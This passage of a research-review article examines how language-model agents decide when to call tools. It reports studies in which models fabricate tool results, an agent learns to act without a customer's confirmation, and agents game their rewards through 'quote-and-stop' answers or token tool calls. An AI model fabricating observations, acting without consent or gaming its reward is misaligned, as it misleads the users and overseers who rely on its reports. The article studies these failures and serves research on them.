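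The researchers then gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, and recorded whether each model used them. The table gives the arithmetic results, with the last two columns calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Needed calls skipped, as a share of all problems | Share of needed calls skipped | Share of other problems on which it called anyway |
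|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 3.5% | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 14.5% | 70% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 30.1% | 74% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 39.0% | 75% | 31% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasize rates calculated over all problems, which range from 14.5% to 39.0% for the three models that mostly made too few calls. Those rates understate how often the models skip calls they need, because they include thousands of problems the models could solve alone. These three models skipped 70% to 75% of the calls they needed. On the factual questions, all four models skipped more than half.

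A skipped call didn't always mean a wrong answer, since a model that fails once in ten attempts will usually be right on a single try. The models are also small, and each question stands alone, unlike a long task in a codebase. Arithmetic also differs from inspecting a system, because a model can work out a sum by itself but can't calculate how many orders a particular shop has. The results measure how well these models recognize and act on their own limits, which an agent must also do when it decides whether to read a file.

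### Recognizing a need without acting on it

A model might skip a needed call because nothing in it registers the need, or because it registers the need and answers anyway. Cheng and colleagues tried to tell these apart by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a hidden state h whether the model needed a tool:

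P(need) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. If it predicts well on questions it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about the need. It predicted fairly well on arithmetic for most models, but less well on the factual questions, probably because their wording gives little sign of how hard they are.

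A second probe predicted whether the model would call the tool, and it also worked well. Each probe's weights define a direction, one towards "needed" and the other towards "call". If the model called tools because of its internal signal that they were needed, the two directions should be aligned. They were partly aligned in some of the middle layers, but close to perpendicular in the late layers at the end of the question, just before the model starts its answer. This is limited evidence that the two signals are disconnected, because almost any two directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

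Tracing individual questions gives a better test. Cheng and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing the actual need, the probe's prediction and the model's action. In most of the errors, the model acted wrongly even though the probe's prediction was right, which they call a knowing-doing gap. This happened even when the probe gave a probability close to 0 or 1, so the errors weren't confined to borderline cases.

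They also let the probe decide when to use a tool, forcing a call when it predicted a need and blocking one when it didn't. On arithmetic problems held back from the probe's training, the share of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On held-back factual questions, it fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama.

Qwen3-8B's improvement on arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because a rule of never calling the calculator would have been wrong on only about 14% of the problems. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing. The same rule would have been wrong on about 41% of its problems, so the probe must have identified many of the problems where that model needed help.

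It is harder to say whether the model "knew". The probe was trained on the results of the ten attempts and may simply have learned to recognize long or complicated sums. A hidden state can contain that information without leading the model to use a calculator. Still, the result suggests that the model skips some calls despite having information about its own limits, and that teaching a model to assess those limits better may not be enough to change what it does.

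### GPT-5.5 and the calls it missed

*To Call or Not to Call* covers larger models, including GPT-5.5. It tested each question without a tool, with a required tool call, and with the model free to choose. It defines the utility of a call as the score with the tool minus the score without it. If a model already answers perfectly without the tool, a call can lower its score but not raise it.

When GPT-OSS-120B was asked about "Sky Blue" without searching, it described the colour and received a perfect score for factual accuracy. With search results about Coventry City football club and a women's team in New Jersey, it wrote about the teams and scored 0.58. Across 500 such questions, searching improved 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling and worsened 32% of those that had been good.

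GPT-5.5's tool calls poorly matched the questions on which the tool would have helped. In the table, "helpful" means that the answer scored higher with the tool than without it.

| Task | Tool | Score without tool | Score when it always calls | Questions on which it chose to call | Questions on which a call was helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing people and things | Search | 0.85 | 0.86 | 32% | 39% |
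| Real users' factual questions | Search | 0.85 | 0.87 | 32% | 40% |
| Short factual questions | Search | 0.65 | 0.57 | 49% | 11% |
| Word problems with large numbers | Calculator | 0.72 | 0.75 | 29% | 4% |
| Multiplication | Calculator | 0.99 | 1.00 | 66% | 1% |

The study reports that GPT-5.5 omitted many beneficial calculator calls on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 word problems. A call was helpful on only about 4% of them, so the model can have missed a few dozen at most. It used the calculator on 29% of the problems, about seven times as many as it needed to. It scored 0.73 when it decided for itself whether to use the calculator, compared with 0.76 for a perfect choice on every problem. Calls may have helped so rarely because a calculator fixes bad arithmetic but doesn't help a model that has set up the problem wrongly.

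On the first task in the table, GPT-5.5 made nearly the right number of search calls, but its score was 0.85, the same as without searching. Perfect choices about when to search would have raised it to 0.94. Some of that difference is luck. The researchers identified the perfect choices after seeing the answers with and without searching, and GPT-5.5 ran with a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts. Picking the better of two varying answers raises the score even if searching contributes nothing, so no real method of choosing could be expected to reach 0.94.

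The researchers also asked models whether they needed help, without mentioning a particular tool. GPT-5.5 rarely answered yes on GSM-Hard, but it sometimes used the calculator after answering no. The answers also varied with the wording of the question. A model's answer that it needs no help is therefore weak evidence about whether it will call a tool, and weaker evidence about whether it should.

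### Calling too often

Many of the other models in the study called a tool almost every time. Gemma3-27B used the calculator on 94% of the GSM-Hard problems, even though it scored higher without it (0.59) than when it always used it (0.55). Llama3.2-3B used it on 97%, and its score fell from 0.18 to 0.02 because it often failed to use the calculator properly or to work the result into its answer. In a separate multiplication test, both models called a tool on every problem.

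Telling models the price of a search didn't reliably stop them from searching too much. In one experiment, the prompt gave a total budget of $10,000, the cost of each search and the number of calls remaining. Most models searched less as the price rose but still overspent. Gemma3-27B and one of the Qwen models often exceeded the budget even when a search cost more than $50. When the prompt left out the number of remaining calls, so that the models had to work it out, none kept to the budget. Training that rewards only the final answer can also encourage needless calls, because it doesn't penalize them.

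An unnecessary calculator call is a much smaller problem than an export with 2,250 missing orders. But the Sky Blue example shows that an irrelevant result can turn a good answer into a worse one. Agents that inspect real systems face a similar risk if they fill their working text with unrelated files.

### How one model makes both errors

A model can call a tool both too often and too seldom on the same task. This happens whenever its decision to call has little to do with need. Llama-3.2-3B called a tool on 28% of the problems that Cheng and colleagues set. It skipped 75% of the calls it needed and called on 31% of the problems it could solve alone. That is slightly worse than picking 28% of the problems at random, which would on average skip 72% of the needed calls and make 28% of the unneeded ones.

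Encouraging such a model to use tools more would reduce the missed calls but increase the wasted ones. To reduce both, it has to get better at recognizing when a tool would help, or at acting on what it already recognizes. For example, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model could have used a calculator to correct 656 of its 1,000 answers to multiplications of very large numbers. It didn't call the calculator for 305 of those 656, and it made 204 calls that didn't help.

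Models may instead be responding to the type of task or the wording of a question. Qwen3-8B called tools too often on arithmetic but skipped 68% of the searches it needed on factual questions. The Mistral model searched on about 80% of the short factual questions but never when asked to describe people and things, even though always searching would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. The description prompt included the phrase "what you know", which may have led the model to answer from memory.

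## How can training data and agent software lead a model to invent observations?

A model that skips a tool call can still write the result the call would have returned, because it learned to write both commands and their results from the same text. Fine-tuning and the harness should prevent the model from writing tool results itself, but either can fail. The best-documented failures come from the harness. The role of training is less certain, and researchers disagree on whether a model should learn to predict what its tools return.

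### Both sides of the transcript

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. That collection includes recorded terminal sessions, bug reports with pasted error messages, and tutorials that show a command followed by its output. For a text y₁, y₂, … the training minimizes

−Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The sum has one term for each token, whether a person typed it or a computer printed it. To predict a tutorial well, the model must predict both the command and the output.

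A world model is a model's learned ability to predict what its environment will do next. Even small language models have a fairly good one for terminals. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on terminal sessions recorded from a larger model. Before the study's training began, Qwen3-8B's average loss on the terminal's output was 0.29 per token for tasks like those in the study's training set, which is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 75%. The equivalent figures for two less familiar sets of tasks were 63% and 70%.

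Writing a whole output from scratch is harder than this test, where the model had the true output up to each token. Terminals also often repeat text already on the screen, which makes the next token easier to predict. An invented output would soon drift from the real one, but it could still look right.

After a tool call, the natural continuation of the transcript is the tool's result. The model normally doesn't write that result itself, because fine-tuning teaches it to end its turn after a call, and the agent software can cut off anything it writes after that.

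### The prize and the frog

A model may treat its own earlier guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds for each arrangement. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. A model then learns from records of many games, which show only the box that the expert opened and what was inside. Half the records show a prize in box 1, half show a prize in box 2, and none shows a frog.

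As a spectator, the model predicts these games correctly. Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box that the expert opens. Before the expert moves, each value of Θ has probability ½. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and the 0 is the chance that the expert opens it when the prize is in box 2. The expert's choice reveals where the prize is, so the spectator should be certain.

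Now the model plays the game itself, with no information about where the prize is. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in the box it picked. It predicts a prize every time but gets a frog in half the games. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

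The calculation fails because the model's choice had nothing to do with where the prize was. A random player opens box 1 with probability ½ in either arrangement, so ½ should replace both the 1 and the 0:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The notation do(A = 1), from the theory of causation, marks the choice as an intervention. The player set A without knowing Θ, so A carries no information about Θ. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The chance of a prize also stays at one half.

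If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the prize must be in box 2. The intervention formula gives that answer, but the spectator's formula gives zero divided by zero because an expert never finds a frog. A real language model would still write something, but the records contain no example to guide it.

The order export example is similar. Programmers who write an export without a loop over pages have often read the documentation or seen a response from the service, so the missing loop in their code is good evidence that the service returns everything at once. A model may leave out the loop on a guess, then reread its own code and treat the missing loop as the same kind of evidence. The programmer's knowledge of the service, which doesn't appear in the file, corresponds to Θ.

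*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to ordinary chat. A model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. The text it is continuing now names Maxwell as the author, and in most human writing such a statement would be true, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. This example is an illustration, and the paper's experiments used small models trained on simple games.

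A fabricated observation could mislead a model even more, because it looks like text that came from a real system in the training data. Ortega and colleagues' definition counts anything the model generates as an action, even text that looks like a tool result, so the model should learn nothing about the environment from it.

The delusion disappears if the records include what the expert knew (Θ), because treating the action A as evidence then leads to the same prediction as treating it as an intervention. Complete traces, which include the file reads behind each decision, should therefore be safer training data than finished code alone.

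Training a model on the results of its own actions also helps. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this eliminates the delusion in the limit. In the box game, if a share m of the records comes from the model's own random play, the proportion of choices followed by a prize is 1 − m/2, which falls from 1 to ½ as m rises from 0 to 1. More games by the expert, or a larger model, would not change the prediction, because the expert's games contain no frogs.

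Developers now train agents extensively on their own actions, so this theory predicts a weaker delusion in current agents than in a model that has only imitated people. But this training helps only if wrong guesses fail in the training environment. If an agent practises only on services that return one page of results, it is never wrong to assume that the first page is complete.

### What the loss mask covers

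Developers commonly teach a model to act as an agent by fine-tuning it on traces of successful runs. They usually exclude the environment's lines from this training with a loss mask, a list with one number for each token. A 1 means that training teaches the model to produce the token, and a 0 means that the model only reads it. A trace of a correct order export would have this mask:

| Part of the trace | Source | Mask |
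|---|---|---|
| "Export all our orders to a spreadsheet." | User | 0 |
| "The service may split the orders into pages, so I'll read the headers first." | Model | 1 |
| A request for the first page of orders | Model | 1 |
| 100 orders, with headers that give 2,350 orders and 24 pages | Environment | 0 |
| A command that runs an export of pages 1 to 24 | Model | 1 |
| "2,350 rows written" | Environment | 0 |
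| "The spreadsheet contains all 2,350 orders." | Model | 1 |

Writing mᵢ for the mask on token i, the training now minimizes

−Σ mᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / Σ mᵢ

The model still reads tokens that have a loss weight of 0. It sees the headers before it learns to write the loop over 24 pages, but it isn't trained to predict them. That seems sensible here, because nothing earlier in the conversation reveals how many orders the shop has. A weight of 1 on the headers would train the model to write "2,350" before it had seen the number.

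Verma (2026) treats this mask as essential in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma warns that training on tool results teaches a model to "hallucinate the environment", writing a predicted tool result instead of calling the tool. The developer may not notice, because the training loss falls smoothly with or without the mask.

A mask can also fail unnoticed. Verma describes a case with Qwen3.5, whose chat template (the rules for turning a conversation into one text) lacks the markers that a common training library uses to find the model's turns. Some versions of the library stop with an error. Others return a mask of all zeros, so the model learns nothing. A developer who turns masking off to get around this trains the model on everything, including web pages and tool results. Verma recommends checking that the mask contains some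 ones, that it is zero for every tool result, and that a decoded example looks right to a human reader.

If the loss mask assigns zero weight to the token that ends the model's turn after a tool call, fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to stop there. The model still tends to write the result next, as it learned to do from ordinary transcripts.

### Does predicting the environment teach a model to invent it?

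Verma gives no measurements to support the warning about training on tool results, and two other teams that trained models to predict those results mostly got better agents.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model to produce only the agent's tokens, and another to produce both the agent's tokens and the terminal's output, weighted equally.

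Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, using GRPO. The model attempts each task several times, and training raises the probability of the agent's tokens from attempts that did better than average and lowers it for those from worse attempts. The researchers tested both versions on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | Tokens it learned in fine-tuning | Success on a single attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts |
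|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Agent's only | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Agent's and terminal's | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent's only | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent's and terminal's | 11.0% | 27.0% |

The smaller model improved on both measures. The larger one solved 24 different tasks instead of 21 but was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt, so the masked version would be better for someone who runs an agent once. The gain appeared only after reinforcement learning. Right after fine-tuning, the 8B model trained on both kinds of token succeeded on 7.9% of attempts, compared with 9.2% for the masked version.

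Shrivastava and colleagues added the prediction task during reinforcement learning instead. Their total loss is the GRPO loss on the agent's tokens plus 0.05 times the prediction loss on the terminal's output. They also tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each task, 445 in all. Adding prediction raised the number of successful attempts from 12 to 23 for Qwen3-8B and from 23 to 48 for Qwen3-14B. For a third model, which had already been trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, the number rose only from 34 to 35.

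Predictions of terminal output improved too. On the familiar tasks, the probability that Qwen3-8B gave the correct token rose from the equivalent of 75% to 93%, while ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed it. But with a larger λ of 0.1, success levelled off or fell. At 0.2, some training runs collapsed into behaviour that produced predictable but useless terminal output, from which an agent will seldom learn anything about its environment.

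An experiment by Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Tool-Star* seems at first to support Verma. They trained a 3B model to use web search and a Python interpreter, normally masking everything the tools returned. When they removed the mask during reinforcement learning, the reward quickly fell to −1, the score for a badly formatted response.

However, removing the mask in GRPO differs from adding a prediction task. Without the mask, GRPO trains on the tool's output as if the model had chosen it. After a worse-than-average attempt, this makes the tool's real output less likely, whereas the prediction loss that Shrivastava and colleagues added always makes it more likely. Dong and colleagues also note that no such collapse occurred in earlier work with a single tool, and suggest that using several tools makes training less stable.

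None of these experiments counted fabricated observations, so they don't settle whether Verma is right. Invented results are unlikely to explain the extra successes, because an agent that only pretends to do the work will generally fail tests of the finished task. But these agents still failed on roughly nine attempts in ten, and a training method could increase both successes and fabrications, so success rates are a poor measure of fabrication.

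With the prediction loss, Qwen3-8B took an average of 19.8 turns per attempt instead of 24.3. Shrivastava and colleagues interpret this as efficiency. The share of attempts that ran out of time also fell, from 19.8% to 9.0%, which fits that interpretation. But the average doesn't show whether the agent cut wasted steps or useful checks.

One of Zhang and colleagues' control experiments comes closer to Verma's concern. They trained the 8B model on terminal output alone, with no loss on the agent's tokens, and its success rate fell from 2.7% to zero. It may have written terminal output where it should have written commands, but Zhang and colleagues don't report what it wrote. The version trained on both kinds of token didn't have this problem.

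A possible explanation is that the model learns where each kind of text belongs. In training, terminal output comes after a marker that opens the environment's turn. In use, the harness writes that marker and supplies the real output, so the model never has to generate that output itself. If this is right, learning to predict observations is fairly safe as long as the model reliably ends its own turn.

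### Thirteen models in one harness

In Gurram's experiments, thirteen models used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, and the harness did not make them stop after a tool call. The fabrication rates come from runs meant to test something else, in which the harness replaced one argument of the first tool call with a plausible wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. That change can't have caused the fabrications, because the runs with fabrications had no executed call to alter.

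The table shows nine of the thirteen models. Each had 200 runs, except GPT-4o, which had 50.

| Model | Runs without a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3 8B | 63% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 0% |
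| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

These rates are probably too low, because the fixed set of rules used to identify fabrications missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged. Under the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's fabrication rate was 65.5%. Gurram treats the judge's figures as provisional until people have labelled the same runs.

By the judge's count, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini both fabricated results in about 14% of runs, but they reached that rate in different ways. GPT-4o-mini made no tool call in 120 runs and fabricated a result in 29 of them. In the rest, it gave answers such as refusals, placeholders or statements of what it intended to do. GPT-4.1-mini used its tools much more reliably, making no call in only 30 runs, but it fabricated a result in 28 of them.

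Gurram had full logs for the nine proprietary models, including 469 runs in which no tool call was executed. In 462 of those runs, the model wrote a call and a final answer together, and the harness skipped the call.

A stop sequence, which is text the developer chooses in advance, could have prevented this. The software running the model halts generation as soon as the model writes that text. Gurram's harness had no stop sequence, so the model could keep writing past the place where the observation belonged. If generation had stopped at the end of the tool call, the harness could have run the tool and returned a real result before the model wrote an answer.

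The way the harness accepts tool calls also affects how often a model makes them. Gurram's prompt described a text format for calls, and the harness searched the output for it. Many models also support native function calling, in which the call is a separate, structured part of the response. Qwen2.5-14B made no tool call in 39% of runs with the text format, compared with 6.5% with native function calling. Gurram doesn't give a fabrication rate for native function calling.

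GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B almost always made their calls under the same conditions, so the harness was only part of the cause. Gurram attributes the fabrication to the combination of model and harness. The rates therefore shouldn't be used as a general ranking of models, and they are weak evidence about current ones, since all thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Training in simulated environments

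The tools in that study were simulations. Gurram ran a smaller experiment to test whether models would invent fewer results with real tools. Four OpenAI models each attempted 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including a web search engine and a Python interpreter. They fabricated results in 44 of the 320 runs with simulated tools and 37 of the 320 with real tools.

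The 2.2-percentage-point difference was well within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance for treating the conditions as equivalent. One of the four models, GPT-4.1, showed a larger drop, from 23.8% to 15.0%. In most pairs where only one run contained a fabrication, the two runs already differed in whether they called a tool, before any tool had returned anything, which suggests ordinary variation between runs.

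This experiment changed the tools during testing, so it can't show what happens when a model learns to act in a simulated environment. Training in simulation is common because agents in reinforcement learning try things that nobody planned. Verma advises developers never to train an agent on a live website where it could submit or delete something, and to use a sandboxed copy, a mock back end or a dry-run mode instead.

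Those substitutes differ in how closely their responses match those of a real environment. Shrivastava and colleagues ran their agents in disposable containers, where real programs produced the files and errors. A mock back end returns only the responses its programmer anticipated. A language model can also write the tool results, as in Long and colleagues' system, but those results may not reflect what the agent has changed.

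Training on recorded outputs avoids invented results because the outputs are real. For example, the terminal sessions that Zhang and colleagues used for fine-tuning contain the terminal's actual responses. But a recording covers only the actions that the original agent took. If that agent never requested page 2 of the orders, the recording can't show what page 2 contains. Recordings therefore suit imitation better than reinforcement learning, in which the model has to try its own actions.

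Dong and colleagues' system uses live tools and stores each request with its result, which it reuses if the model repeats the request. This is reasonable for a calculation or a web search, but it would give the wrong contents for a file that the agent has changed since the first request.

Some developers train a model as a simulator before they train it to act. Zhang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld as an example, and they tested the same order of training on their own data. Their models learned to predict terminal output in one pass and the agent's tokens in a second, then went through the usual reinforcement learning. The 8B version succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts on 23.6% of tasks, the same as the version that never learned to predict terminal output. This suggests that learning to simulate first doesn't automatically produce a better agent, though it doesn't show whether the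 approach helped Qwen-AgentWorld itself.

Simulated training could plausibly encourage guessing. If a language model writes the tool results, it may share many of the agent's expectations, so its results will tend to confirm the agent's guesses. The agent's chance of being right, q in the rule for when to look, would then be higher in training than in the real world. For example, a simulated shop that always returns every order on one page would never expose an agent's failure to loop through further pages. The agent could learn not to check because checking gains it little in the simulator.

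The nearest evidence comes from another control by Zhang and colleagues, who replaced the terminal output in their training sessions with output from other sessions, so that it no longer followed from the commands. The model trained on this mismatched output succeeded on a single attempt 3.7% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the model trained on matching output. After an error, it repeated exactly the same command 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model. Training on mismatched output seems to have made the model less responsive to what the terminal printed.

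A decent simulator would produce far fewer mismatches than this. Repeating a failed command is also different from inventing its result. The repetition may be easy to correct, since reinforcement learning cut it to below 1% in the main models, although Zhang and colleagues don't report trying this on the model with mismatched output.

Human code may contribute in a similar way. Programmers routinely use mocks, and models learn from their repositories. Someone who writes a fake order service with a single page of results may know that the real service works that way, but the repository often contains only the fake. A model trained on that code can write a similar mock without knowing how the real service works.

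This explanation would fit the finding that coding agents add mocks to tests more often than other contributors do, but so would simpler ones, such as the convenience of mocks or [rewards for passing tests]. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the amount of mocked code in a model's training data, or train one model on real tool results and a matching model on simulated ones, and count the observations that each model invents. None of the experiments described here did either.

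## Which rewards make guessing pay?

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward, so an agent will learn to guess if guessing scores better than checking. Developers often use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. Under such a reward, guessing scores better whenever the drawbacks of checking outweigh the improvement in the chance of success. In practice, one agent trained with an outcome reward stopped waiting for its user's consent, while another came to call its tools three times as often.

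### The arithmetic of a guess

Suppose an agent trains on tasks like the order export, with a reward of 1 for a complete spreadsheet and 0 for an incomplete one. Many of the training shops are small, so an agent that assumes a single page of orders succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that looks first succeeds 85% of the time, but looking reduces its reward by 0.10, perhaps through a penalty for each call or a discount for taking longer. The average reward is 0.80 for guessing and 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 for looking. Training will therefore favour guessing, even though guessing produces more incomplete spreadsheets.

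A developer can reverse this with a penalty, p. How large it has to be depends on what triggers it:

| What the penalty applies to | Guessing earns | Looking earns | Looking pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim made without looking, right or wrong | 0.80 − p | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Wrong claims made without looking | 0.80 − 0.20p | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Every wrong result, whether or not the agent looked | 0.80 − 0.20p | 0.75 − 0.15p | 1.00 |

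Only one guess in five is wrong, so a penalty on wrong guesses has to be five times as large as a penalty on every guess to discourage guessing equally. A penalty on every wrong result, whether or not the agent guessed, has to be larger still, because agents that query the environment fail almost as often as agents that guess.

A developer can apply the penalty on every wrong result by grading the spreadsheet alone. The other two penalties require a person or program to read the trace and decide whether the agent looked. If that review catches only a fifth of the unsupported claims, the penalty on them has to exceed 0.25 instead of 0.05. A fabricated observation might also pass for a real check.

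Penalizing every unsupported claim can push an agent to check guesses that are safe enough to act on. With a penalty of 0.06, a guess that is right 99.9% of the time still earns about 0.94, more than the 0.90 that a perfect check would earn after the deduction for checking. With a penalty of 0.10 or more, the agent would earn more by checking even that guess.

If looking didn't reduce the reward in this example, it would earn 0.85 and beat the guess even without a penalty on the guess. An outcome reward therefore favours guessing when checks greatly reduce the reward or rarely change the result, but not by itself.

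### A customer's missing "yes"

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained agents on a customer service benchmark for an online shop, with a language model playing the customer. The reward depended only on whether the shop's database ended up in the right state, not on whether the customer had agreed to the changes.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on conversations in which it received every sentence the customer said. They then replaced some of the customer's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. When the missing sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. The trained model went ahead 78% of the time.

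Training raised the success rate, which the reward measured, from 46.7% to 53.9% when the agent received everything the customer said, and from 32.0% to 41.2% when about 40% of the customer's sentences were hidden. A simulated customer has a fixed task and will presumably approve any action that fits it, so "yes" was a good guess and asking again could seldom improve the database. A real customer might have said "no, wait". The agent also never encountered a hidden reply in training, so it may have learned that any reply to a request for confirmation means "go ahead".

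Agents behave differently when the missing information is hard to guess. Another version of the model, trained with some sentences hidden, asked for missing order numbers, email addresses and similar details in 76% of cases, and it eventually obtained 94% of the details it lacked. An agent that invents an order number will usually fail the database check, so the same kind of reward encourages asking here. The two versions were trained differently, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

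Rewarding agents for asking didn't help. On a second benchmark, in which agents book restaurants, hotels and trains, Bao and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward if the agent tried to recover missing information or, in a second version, only if it succeeded. Neither bonus changed the agent's behaviour or its success rate. They trained with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, and the bonuses created a difference that the task reward hadn't already created in only 6.6% of groups of attempts in the first version and 1.9% in the second. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message.

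GRPO also gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so a useful question is rewarded as much as a pointless repeated search. Bao and colleagues changed this by having the agent write down what the task requires and what is still missing, then comparing turns from different attempts that had reached the same point.

In one illustration, the agent asks for the missing day in two attempts and later books a table. In a third, it tries to book without the day and fails. Ordinary GRPO scores every turn of the failed attempt −1. The new method subtracts a further 1.09 from the turn where the agent skipped the question. With it, a 2-billion-parameter model completed 76.8% of booking tasks with hidden sentences, compared with 72.0% under GRPO.

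That should discourage guesses that lead to failure. It would probably not restore the lost confirmations, because it multiplies the reward by 0.95 for each further turn the agent needs. An agent that goes ahead without a "yes" and gets the database right would get a slightly higher reward than one that asks again.

### Two collapses in tool use

Rewards meant to encourage tool use can eliminate it. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images by writing code, for example to crop and enlarge part of a picture. Besides the reward for a correct answer, an attempt could receive a bonus of up to 0.2, depending on the share of its tool calls that ran properly and produced a helpful image.

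In one version, the agent got the bonus only if its final answer was correct. The share of calls that failed to run peaked at about 18%, and the number of calls then dropped towards zero and never recovered. In the other, the bonus didn't depend on the answer. Failures stayed low, and the agent settled on about one call per question.

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to hard questions. On questions the model would get wrong anyway, it earned no bonus however well it used the tool, so training did nothing to keep its code working. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bonus was never negative and calling the tool earned at least as much of it as not calling. Something else must have made calling the tool less rewarding than not calling it, and broken code could have done so by lowering the chance of a correct answer.

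Rewarding tool calls whether or not they help can also lead a model to make useless ones. When Wang and colleagues stopped weighting the reward by helpfulness, the model produced many images that missed what the question was about. Among correct answers that used the tool on a benchmark of very high-resolution pictures, the share with at least one helpful image fell from 53.1% to 9.8%.

The other collapse was more abrupt. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with Freebase, a large database of linked facts. The agent had four commands for listing an item's relations or the items at the other end of a relation. For 250 training steps, it got better at finding answers with these commands. Over the next 50, its average number of calls per question fell from 3.0 to 1.0, and its share of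 exactly correct answers fell from 39.5% to zero. The collapse occurred in all four runs with different random seeds.

Only a quarter of this reward depended on whether the answer was correct. Half depended on the kinds of tool call the agent made, and the last quarter on the share of calls that returned something the agent quoted in its answer. An agent that makes three calls and quotes a result from one of them gets a third of the marks for that last part, but it would get all of them if it made one call, copied any item from the result as its answer and stopped.

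Sun and Kazakov propose that the agent discovered this "quote-and-stop" strategy. The total reward was higher just after the collapse than before it. When they required two different calls with non-empty results before rewarding quotation, the collapse didn't happen in any of three runs, which they followed for 300 to 400 steps.

An earlier reward in the same study taught the agent to call its tools without using the results. The agent earned reward for well-formed calls and for reasoning that matched them, as well as for correct answers. It learned to make exactly one call per question, always with a command that never returned an empty list. It answered 32.5% of 3,531 questions correctly, but only one of those answers quoted something the tool had returned. Taking its tools away made almost no difference to its success, so it must have been answering from memory. Its traces would contain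 a real query and a real observation for every question, followed by a guess.

Sun and Kazakov also tried rewarding only correct answers. The model stopped writing answers in the required format, so those runs give no evidence about whether this reward would have encouraged guessing.

### When an outcome reward increases tool use

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found the opposite effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, an outcome reward and no penalty for using the tool. The average number of tool turns per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Tool use also rose in a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

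They explain it with a version of the rule for when to look. If the reward depends only on the outcome and subtracts nothing for calls, a call raises the expected reward whenever it improves the chance of success at all, even by a hundredth of a percentage point.

That explains calls that help a little, but not calls that add nothing, because such a reward neither favours nor discourages them. Some of these useless calls may result from how GRPO assigns credit. If a successful attempt contains four useful calls and three useless ones, training makes all seven more likely.

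To test whether the lack of a penalty for tool calls was responsible, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 per call, and −1 for a wrong one. Tool turns in training fell from 6.8 to 2.8. Across three mathematics benchmarks, average tool turns fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. The largest drop was on the 2024 AIME competition, from 40.0% to 35.8%, but that benchmark has only 30 problems.

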